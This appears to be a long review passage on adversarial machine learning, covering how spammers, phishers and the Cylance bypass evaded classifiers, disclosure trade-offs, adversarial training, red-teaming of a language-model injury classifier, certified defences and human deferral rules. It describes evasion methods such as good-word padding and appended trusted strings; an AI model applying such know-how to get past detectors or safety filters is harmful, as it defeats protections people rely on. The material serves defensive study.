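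A black-box attacker usually has to learn from queries. This is easier if the system returns a confidence score as well as an answer, but an answer alone is enough. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier, compute adversarial examples for it, and hope they also fool the real one.

Some deployed systems reveal little to outsiders. A spammer can open an email account and see which test messages arrive, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that nobody builds a network intrusion detector for outsiders to query. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The detector also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may never learn which action triggered the response.

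The altered input also has to work in the real world. An attacker can brighten any pixel of a picture, but a malicious program must still run after the change. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which attacks designed for images produced impossible inputs when applied to security data.

A blind spot can spare an attacker much of this work because one discovery may serve for thousands of inputs. A perturbation computed for one photograph usually has to be computed again for the next. The exceptions are universal perturbations, which cause errors when added to most images and carry over between types of network. They are as reusable as a blind spot, but finding one takes more technical skill than noticing that a filter lets through messages containing certain words.

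### Good words in spam

By 2005, spammers were already padding their messages with words that are common in legitimate email. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this worked. One of the filters they tested was naive Bayes, the most popular type at the time, which gives each message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

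The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold. A word that is eight times as common in legitimate email as in spam lowers the score by log 8, or about 2.1. In an invented example, a spam message that starts 10 points above the threshold would barely get through if the attacker added five such words. With ten, it would score about 11 points below the threshold, and the filter would misclassify it with high confidence. A person would still recognise the message as spam because the advertisement itself hasn't changed.

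These words are rare in spam, so the filter counts them as evidence that a message is legitimate. A spammer can exploit this by adding as many of them as they like.

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but training sets those weights to separate the two classes directly. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, how many test messages it took to find those words.

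| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guess, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The educated guess was to add words common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, but getting past the maximum entropy filter took 735 of them. A spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which source of words to use.

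The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter at the same rate of false alarms, but it relied more heavily on single words. Its strongest feature supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter was therefore easier to beat for anyone who could query it, even though it was more accurate on the ordinary test.

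Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on how often the spammer can reuse the words:

queries per success = queries made / (inputs sent × share that get through)

If a spammer uses 3,083 queries for the quick search and then sends 10 million messages that the filter would have blocked, half get through, or about 1,600 messages per query. A perturbation that takes 1,000 queries to find and works on one image yields one success per 1,000 queries. The tasks differ, so the exact ratio means little, but reuse clearly gives the attacker far more successes per query. Lowd and Meek also judge the number of queries by the scale of the attack. They consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

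Retraining on the padded messages restored both filters to about their original performance, so the value of a word list depends on how many messages the spammer can send before the next retraining.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek formalized the attacker's task. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, but they asked how an attacker could learn just enough to beat it when every change to an input carries a penalty.

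### What phishers actually do

Researchers have since developed much more powerful attacks, but there is little sign that criminals use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly rely on simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

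They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same case, report 4,600 uncertain samples for the image classifier, 100 of them adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation that researchers use.

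Many of the failures came from ordinary change that the developers couldn't have predicted. Someone who builds a phishing page in a new style may get past the classifier without trying to fool it.

This is good evidence that low-effort tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses high-effort ones. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind handles uncertainty. The detector compares each page with the websites of well-known brands. If a page closely resembles a brand's site without being one of its real pages, the detector blocks it. If the resemblance is weak, the detector treats the page as harmless. Pages in between reach the user but also go into a queue for analysts.

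The uncertain pages are therefore known unknowns. Confident errors never enter the queue, so studying it can't reveal them, and a carefully computed perturbation would probably cause a confident error. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients, but say they can't yet prove it. They call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards.

A confident error is also more useful to an attacker because it isn't sent to the review queue and can keep working until someone reports it. An uncertain page gets through once, but an analyst may then label it, and the company can use it to improve the detector.

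A phisher gains from a missed page only if a person also believes it. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of real phishing pages that a company's detector had missed. Most were so badly made that the researchers expected people to suspect them. They showed a selection of good and bad pages to 126 people without saying that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while others were easily recognised by most. A count of missed pages therefore overstates what attackers gain, and a classifier's owner with limited time should start with the pages that fool both the classifier and people.

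The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attacker's costs. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used only 320 but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. A criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

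### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to detect malicious files. The most detailed public account is CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that publicises software vulnerabilities.

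The weakness closely resembles the one in the spam filters. The part of the product's model meant to recognise trusted software gave too much weight to certain strings of text. An attacker could append such strings to a malicious program without rewriting it, so the program would still work, and the classifier would often label the file harmless.

The researchers reported getting about 85% of the malicious files they tried past the classifier, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant to an attacker, who would need little effort either way. At a 50% success rate, someone with five different malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent.

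BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that this was a "universal bypass". It said that the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product also monitored memory and controlled which scripts could run. NIST's taxonomy calls the attack universal in the sense that one change works on many different files. Both descriptions can be right, because NIST's is about the classifier and BlackBerry's is about the whole product.

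The whole product matters more to an attacker than the classifier alone. If 85% of altered files get past the classifier and the other protections stop 80% of those (the 80% is invented), only 17% succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues make this argument about Facebook's spam detector, where an attacker has to get past every layer. A blind spot in one layer is still useful, but researchers who test a classifier on its own can't tell how useful.

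### Incidents and demonstrations

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers. They count the attack on Cylance as a demonstration, along with attacks by Palo Alto Networks on detectors of malware traffic and an attack on Proofpoint's email protection, in which researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it against the real system. Vassilev and colleagues report that none of these demonstrations led to attacks in the wild, but this is hard to know for certain because malware that a detector labels harmless may go unnoticed.

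Their examples of real attacks are the phishing pages and attempts to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. ID.me counted more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures or videos of somebody else. The figure doesn't show how often the classifier failed. In a later case, prosecutors said a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

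More recent technical work still relies heavily on laboratory attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a system in real use. The attack uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tries various combinations of them. Trying more combinations helped at first, but the benefit soon tapered off because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important places. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients, and suggests that they could choose changes at random and keep the best. That version of the search would take less work, but it is still more systematic than blurring a logo.

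*A No-Defense Defense* goes further and calls gradient-based attacks impractical against real intrusion detectors. It says there is no concrete evidence that an attacker has ever used gradients to evade one. The paper is from 2026, but it takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues rather than from a new search for incidents. It also argues, independently of that claim, that attackers have little reason to try anything harder while simple changes still work, since these are trivial to make and require no queries or knowledge of the model.

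### Whether to publish a blind spot

A person who finds a blind spot in someone else's classifier has to decide whom to tell. The owner needs the details to repair it, but an attacker can also use them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a publication deadline can limit attacks. Suppose criminals already use a weakness for 10 attacks a day, publication would raise that to 100, and the owner can repair it in three days. If the finder reports it privately and the owner acts at once, there are 3 × 10 = 30 attacks before the repair. If the finder publishes immediately, there are 3 × 100 = 300. But if the owner ignores private reports and the finder stays silent for 90 days, there are 90 × 10 = 900, and the weakness is still there. A finder who can't tell how the owner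 will react could set a deadline of, say, 14 days. Even if the owner starts the repair only after publication, there are 14 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 440 attacks.

SecurityWeek reported that Skylight withheld some details of the Cylance weakness to prevent abuse, but published before BlackBerry could release a patch. Within days, BlackBerry fixed the version that scored files on its own servers, and CERT/CC dates the automatic patch to 21 July, three days after publication. Public pressure may have sped up the fixes, but nobody knows how quickly BlackBerry would have acted on a private report. For those three days, attackers knew that the weakness existed and customers had no patch. BlackBerry asked researchers to contact it directly in future.

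Publication also helped people other than the classifier's owner. CERT/CC's notice advised customers to add other kinds of protection, in case the patch didn't stop every similar bypass. It also advised makers of other security products, whom a private report to Cylance would not have reached, to test their classifiers. The next day, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the notice and the patch.

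However, coordinated disclosure works best when the repair removes the weakness, and a classifier's blind spots often can't be fully repaired. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It also thought Skylight's method would probably reveal weaknesses in other companies' products.

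The best argument for withholding at least the method is that, if it also works against products nobody has repaired, publishing it can do harm long after the first owner has released a patch. A finder can limit that harm by describing the type of weakness but withholding the details needed to reproduce it. But this protects little if the weakness is easy to rediscover, and it makes the claim harder for other researchers to check.

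Withholding a weakness also achieves less when attackers already know about it. Lowd and Meek described adding good words as one of the most common techniques among spammers, so their paper can hardly have revealed it. The paper did show how much better the attack becomes with queries, which some spammers may not have known, and it gave filter owners a reason to retrain more often. The masking and blurring that Apruzzese and colleagues found had also been public for decades. Owners can probably learn more than attackers from the publication of weaknesses like these.

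Owners can also offer bug bounties, paying people who report weaknesses privately. Apruzzese and colleagues propose them because researchers struggle to get access to real systems. Two studies give some reason to think bounties could work. In the 2021 phishing contest, outsiders who knew about phishing found ways past the detector in a few hundred queries. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to beat a classifier, which they likened to hiring hackers to test a firm's security. Neither study shows that a standing bounty would attract people who could earn more by selling or using what they find.

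A bounty for classifiers would also have to pay only for new kinds of error, because paying for every error would reward people for sending near copies of an error they had already reported. Someone would then have to decide whether two reports describe the same blind spot.

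## Does searching for failures make a classifier harder to attack?

The owner of a classifier can look for the same errors an attacker would and repair them first. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered once they were retrained on padded messages, but that kind of repair comes only after an attack. Adversarial training makes the search part of training. At every step, a program attacks the current classifier, which then learns from the altered inputs.

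### A search inside the training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

choose the weights that minimise: average over the training data of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(weights, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on input x with true class y. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered input.

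Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats by two measurements. Ear shape is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a faint fur texture is 0.1 for a dog and −0.1 for a cat. The classifier gives ear shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 10, and labels the animal a dog if the weighted sum is positive. A dog scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so the classifier correctly labels it a dog with confidence 0.88.

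Now let the attacker change each measurement by up to 0.2. The inner step lowers ear shape to 0.8 and texture to −0.1. The total falls to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, the answer becomes "cat", and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.80. The outer step then changes each weight by:

step size × (1 − confidence in the true class) × altered measurement

The classifier's confidence in "dog" is now 0.45. With a step size of 1, the weight on ear shape rises by 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, to 1.44, and the weight on texture falls by 0.055, to 9.945. If the attacker makes the same change again, the total is 1.44 × 0.8 − 9.945 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the classifier outputs "dog".

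Ordinary training on the unaltered dog would have raised both weights. Adversarial training lowered the weight on texture because the attacker can reverse that cue. Ilyas and colleagues call such a cue a non-robust feature.

For this classifier, a single step finds the worst allowed change. In a neural network, the slopes change as the image changes, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes several small steps. It starts from a random point within the limit. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. On the small CIFAR-10 images, they took seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, so each update of the weights needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

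A seven-step attack may not find the worst change. To see how much the attack might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other attacks that follow the gradient won't find anything much worse.

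The network also has to be large enough. When they trained a small network against this attack, it gave every image the same answer, although ordinary training worked on the same network. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack.

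### Robust accuracy today

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tested within a stated limit, so testing with weak attacks overstates it. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth needs only the classifier's outputs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that the fourth guards against defences that merely make the gradients useless.

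Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, with ordinary classifiers. The limits below are the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

| Benchmark and limit | Classifiers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Average of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
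| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average defended classifier gets fewer than half the attacked photographs right, even when the attacks are held to half the limit. The ten most robust of the 30 defended classifiers average 77.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary classifier gets 91.0%.

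The best CIFAR-10 result is a large improvement on 2017, but an attacker can still flip about one in five of the answers that the classifier would otherwise get right. Some of these errors may not be real failures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a classifier that reached 73.7% under the same test, helped by more computing power and better synthetic training images. The paper also estimates that accuracy would level off below 100% with further scaling. People misclassified many of the altered images that the classifier got wrong. An altered image that people also get wrong isn't really an adversarial example, so 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark.

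Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robustness rarely report how much accuracy is lost on ordinary inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one. Part of the difference comes from the type of network. Defended networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar type.

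Whether the robust classifier is the better choice depends on how often anyone attacks. Suppose the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets every attacked image wrong and the robust one gets 75.3% of them right. The robust classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of all inputs are attacked at the full strength used in the test. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about one input in 1,300. A photo-sorting service would probably do better with the ordinary classifier, but a system that controls access to a building might not.

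### Why many defences failed

Adversarial training is one of few defences whose early claims held up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which were said to withstand attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, often without their designers realising it. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that broke six of these completely and one partly. Without any adversarial training that their designers had added, the six fell to between 0 and 9% accuracy.

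Suppose such a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because a change that pushes a pixel over a rounding boundary still reaches the classifier. Athalye and colleagues' solution was to send the image through the defence as usual but calculate the slopes as if the rounding did nothing. These slopes are slightly wrong, but good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

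Other defences altered each image at random, such as by resizing it, which kept changing the gradient. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. A third group put the image through many repeated calculations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues got around this by rewriting the problem in terms of variables that give a usable gradient.

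They also listed warning signs that a test is too weak: a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps, an attacker who can see only the classifier's answers beats one who knows its weights, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. Mądry and colleagues give an example of a result that fails this kind of check, from an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by just 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

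Athalye and colleagues found no such problem with the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under their attacks. They also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Evaluation has improved since then, but unevenly. AutoAttack provides a standard, reasonably strong test, and when its inventors applied it to more than 50 defended classifiers, many were over ten percentage points less robust than claimed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider resistance to small changes largely unsolved after a decade of work and say that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. Athalye and colleagues' work also shows that a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

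Rando and colleagues think matters are worse for language models. Researchers have to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, whereas it is clear what counts as an error for an image classifier. Attackers can also write whatever they like to a language model, while there are clear limits on how much they may change an image, and companies update their language models without saying so. Automatic attacks on image classifiers outperform people, but people still find the worst inputs for language models. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average than older ones, but see little improvement in the worst case.

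### Failures found by people

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes to guarantee that the meaning stays the same, so people often have to write the adversarial examples and check the labels. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The task stood in for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic.

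Hired contractors attacked the classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each of three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote a passage and a continuation and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the text if they thought it described an injury and the classifier put the probability of one below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the contractors' successful texts. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, and people labelled them.
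3. Contractors used a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and, when they clicked on a word, suggested replacements in order of how much each would lower the score.

Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
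| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure, and the tool roughly halved it. So a contractor with the tool could beat the final classifier in 26 minutes, almost as fast as a contractor without it could beat the original. That would hardly hinder an attacker who needs only one error that works repeatedly.

The error rate on ordinary text didn't change measurably. Both the original and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and false alarms fell from 25.5% to 24.5% of harmless texts. The final classifier was therefore not measurably worse on ordinary text, but there is no evidence that it failed less often there either. With only two misses to begin with, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the miss rate. Misses were rare largely because the classifier was set to block any text that it gave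 more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Such a cautious setting was practical because the language model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Repairs can create new failures elsewhere, as in the Whac-A-Mole problem, but that doesn't seem to have happened much here. Texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant than the original classifier's, though only one researcher judged this, after reading ten texts per classifier. The worst of the ten for the original classifier had a character who had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that somebody's father had died.

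These figures depend on who searched for the failures. Ziegler and colleagues note that contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and that team members who used the same tool with other tactics found more direct injuries. A classifier that has become harder for contractors to beat has not necessarily become harder for more inventive attackers to beat.

Adversarial NLI (Nie and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of loop, but to build a benchmark. The task is to judge whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and a target answer and tried to write a statement that the current model would get wrong. Other people checked the labels. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model for each new one. Dynabench (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a web platform covering several language tasks, so that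 a benchmark could become harder as models improved.

Both projects mainly produced difficult examples for training and testing models, whereas Ziegler and colleagues wanted one classifier that would almost never fail. The goal affects how hard it is to find failures. Ziegler and colleagues observe that most earlier projects chose tasks on which people could easily fool the model without help. Their own classifier was good enough that contractors began to struggle to fool it after the first round, so the researchers built the tool.

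In early work, one to three rounds of such a loop reduced the kinds of error the writers had found, but didn't always improve results on other tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran 20 rounds in 2021, on a small set of passages. On a test written by experts, models trained on the resulting examples made about a quarter fewer errors than models trained on examples from writers who weren't trying to fool a model. The gain thus extended to inputs from outside the loop, but a long loop is much easier to run on a few passages than on everything a deployed classifier might see.

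### Attacks that the training did not include

The central objection is that training on known failures protects only against similar ones. The clearest support comes from training on attacks that are too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained only on single-step attacks of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues invented. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the network classified 61.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack. With a limit of 8/255, it classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

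Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in 2017 and offered an explanation. When the limit on changes to an image is small, the loss rises in a nearly straight line within it, so a single step gets close to the worst change. With a larger limit, the loss no longer rises this way, and single steps produce a narrow set of altered images. The network can learn to recognise these without becoming robust to anything else.

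Training on a stronger attack protects against more than that attack. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on seven-step attacks and then tested it on others:

| Attack, all within 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 30 steps, aimed at a different measure of error | 46.8% |
| Seven steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
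| Seven steps, computed on an ordinary network of the same design | 86.0% |

The new attacks did little more damage than the familiar one. The last two rows cover black-box attackers who use a substitute model. Their attack hardly works if the substitute is an ordinary network. Most real attackers have no access to the weights, so the headline figures for robust accuracy probably understate the protection against them.

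However, all of these attacks stay within the limit used in training. When the researchers enlarged the limit for their handwritten-digit classifier, accuracy dropped sharply just past the value it had trained on. Athalye and colleagues add that training only on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel gives limited protection against attacks that limit the straight-line distance instead. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, accuracy was worse than random guessing. Ford and colleagues' test in fog showed that adversarial training can also make a classifier worse on changes that no attacker made.

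The fan fiction experiment partly answers the objection. Contractors needed more time with the rewriting tool against each successive classifier, including those trained only on manually written texts and paraphrases. Training on examples from one search method therefore gave some protection against another. But similar contractors did all the searching, and all their texts described injuries in short stories.

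The objection therefore mostly holds for new kinds of change, but mostly fails for new ways of searching for the same kind of change, provided that the attack used in training was strong. It also applies to programs that try to detect and reject attacks. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) describe a detector trained on known attacks that caught those attacks but did poorly against an unknown strategy. They think the attacker has the advantage whenever the attacker moves second and knows the defence.

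Limits on pixel changes don't cover the bank phishing pages and padded spam in the previous section. For such attacks, the owner's best option is probably to keep collecting new failures and retraining, which makes attacks harder but never prevents them all.

### What a guarantee adds

A certified defence replaces the search with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. For the invented classifier with two measurements, the proof is arithmetic. After the training step, a dog scores 1.44 + 0.99 = 2.43, and changes of up to 0.2 to each measurement can lower the total by at most 0.2 × (1.44 + 9.945) = 2.28. The total stays positive, so no attack within that limit can succeed, even one not yet invented.

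A neural network is too complicated for this simple sum, but there are other ways to get a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Others had already proposed the technique with looser guarantees when Cohen and colleagues proved a tight one in 2019. If the most common answer wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change shorter than this distance can alter the result:

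guaranteed distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations, as in Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The first drawback is computing time, because the system can only estimate p from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the owner can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.933, which guarantees a distance of 0.37. To guarantee 0.80 with the same certainty, 10,000 copies would all have to agree, and the system would have to classify that many copies of every image. The noise also hides detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

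Other certified networks avoid the repeated sampling because their design limits how fast the output can change with the input. If the right class is ahead by 0.5 and the lead can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the answer. But this limit restricts what the network can learn. *LipShiFT* (2025), which introduces a network of this type, lists an earlier one that classified 78.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 71.3% under AutoAttack within a straight-line distance of 36/255, or 0.14. Any image with a guarantee at that distance would survive the attack, so at most 71.3% of the images had one.

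By comparison, the 20 classifiers in Bunzel's list that defend against changes of up to a distance of 0.5 average 91.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 76.4% under AutoAttack. They do better on both measures, with a limit more than three times as large, but their robustness isn't proven. Newer certified networks have narrowed the gap, and *LipShiFT* reports that its own models don't yet match the best of them.

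A guarantee also covers only the stated kind of change, and it doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. For example, the invented classifier that used only average brightness would get a guarantee for labelling a white dog "cat".

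## When should the classifier hand a case to a person?

Repairs and defences leave some blind spots, but the owner can still avoid many of the resulting errors by giving those cases to people who classify them correctly. A hybrid system therefore needs a deferral rule, which specifies when a case goes from the classifier to a person.

### What a review has to save

The basic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Let p be the probability that the classifier's answer is right. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of an error. If it defers, the owner pays for a review. It should therefore defer when:

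(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose an error costs $50 and a review costs $2. If p is the classifier's chance of being right, a review is worth paying for when 1 − p is more than 2/50, so the classifier should hand the case to a person whenever p is below 0.96.

This version treats the reviewer as infallible. If the person is right with probability q, the owner also pays for the person's errors:

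(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review + (1 − q) × cost of an error

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, deferring costs $2 + 0.1 × $50 = $7, and the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.86. Chow's rule would send a case at 0.90 to a person, but the fuller rule leaves it with the classifier, whose expected cost is only $5.

If reviews are free, the costs cancel out and the classifier should defer whenever q is higher than p. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule gives the fewest errors, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) starts from the same rule. Both p and q depend on the case. A doctor may know things about a patient that aren't in the X-ray, so a person can sometimes do better than even the best possible classifier.

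If people can review only some of the cases, they should get the ones where q exceeds p by the most, which aren't always the ones with the lowest p.

### Training the classifier for the cases it keeps

An obvious way to apply the rule is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare that prediction with the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that this uses some of the classifier's capacity on cases it will never have to decide.

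Suppose there are 600 cases of type A, which the person always gets right, and 400 of type B, which the person often gets wrong. A simple classifier trained on all the cases balances the two types and gets 70% of each right. If the person takes all of type A, the system makes 120 errors. Another classifier gets 95% of type B right but only 50% of type A. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 68% instead of 70%, but if the person still takes type A, the system makes only 20 errors.

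Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), trains the classifier and the routing rule together, so it can find the second classifier. Their objective counts the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag point out that minimising this objective doesn't necessarily lead to the best rule, and they propose an objective that does, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

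Their method treats "defer" as an extra class. The network gives a score to each ordinary class and to "defer", and the scores add up to 1. For each training example, the loss is:

loss = −log(score of the true class) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log(score of "defer")

If the person got an example wrong, the second term disappears and training raises only the score of the true class. If the person got it right, training also raises the score of "defer". After ideal training, the score of each class is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the score of "defer" is q / (1 + q).

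Suppose a picture shows a dog with probability 0.9 and the person has a 0.8 chance of being right. The scores are 0.50 for "dog", 0.06 for "cat" and 0.44 for "defer", so the classifier answers "dog". If the person's chance rises to 0.95, "dog" gets 0.46 and "defer" gets 0.49, so the picture goes to the person. An owner can also give less weight to the first term on examples the person gets right, which makes the classifier concentrate on the ones the person gets wrong.

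The method adds only one output and a different loss, but it requires records of people's decisions on the training examples, which are often scarce. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore returns to training the two parts separately, and extends the routing to several experts.

Whether learning to defer helps with a blind spot depends on the cause. The training data for the pneumothorax classifier included collapsed lungs without a chest drain. If doctors do better than the classifier on those X-rays, the routing rule could learn to send them to a doctor. But if the training photographs contain no white dogs, the routing rule is no more able to learn about them than the classifier was.

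### Asking people while the classifier learns

Bansal and Weld's example of a hybrid system works differently. Werling, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *On-the-Job Learning with Bayesian Decision Theory*, start with no labelled data at all. Inputs arrive one after another, and the system has to answer each one accurately from the beginning. It can first ask paid online workers about any part of an input, and it learns from their replies, so it needs them less and less. It chooses its questions to maximise:

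expected accuracy − (number of questions × price of a question + time taken × price of time)

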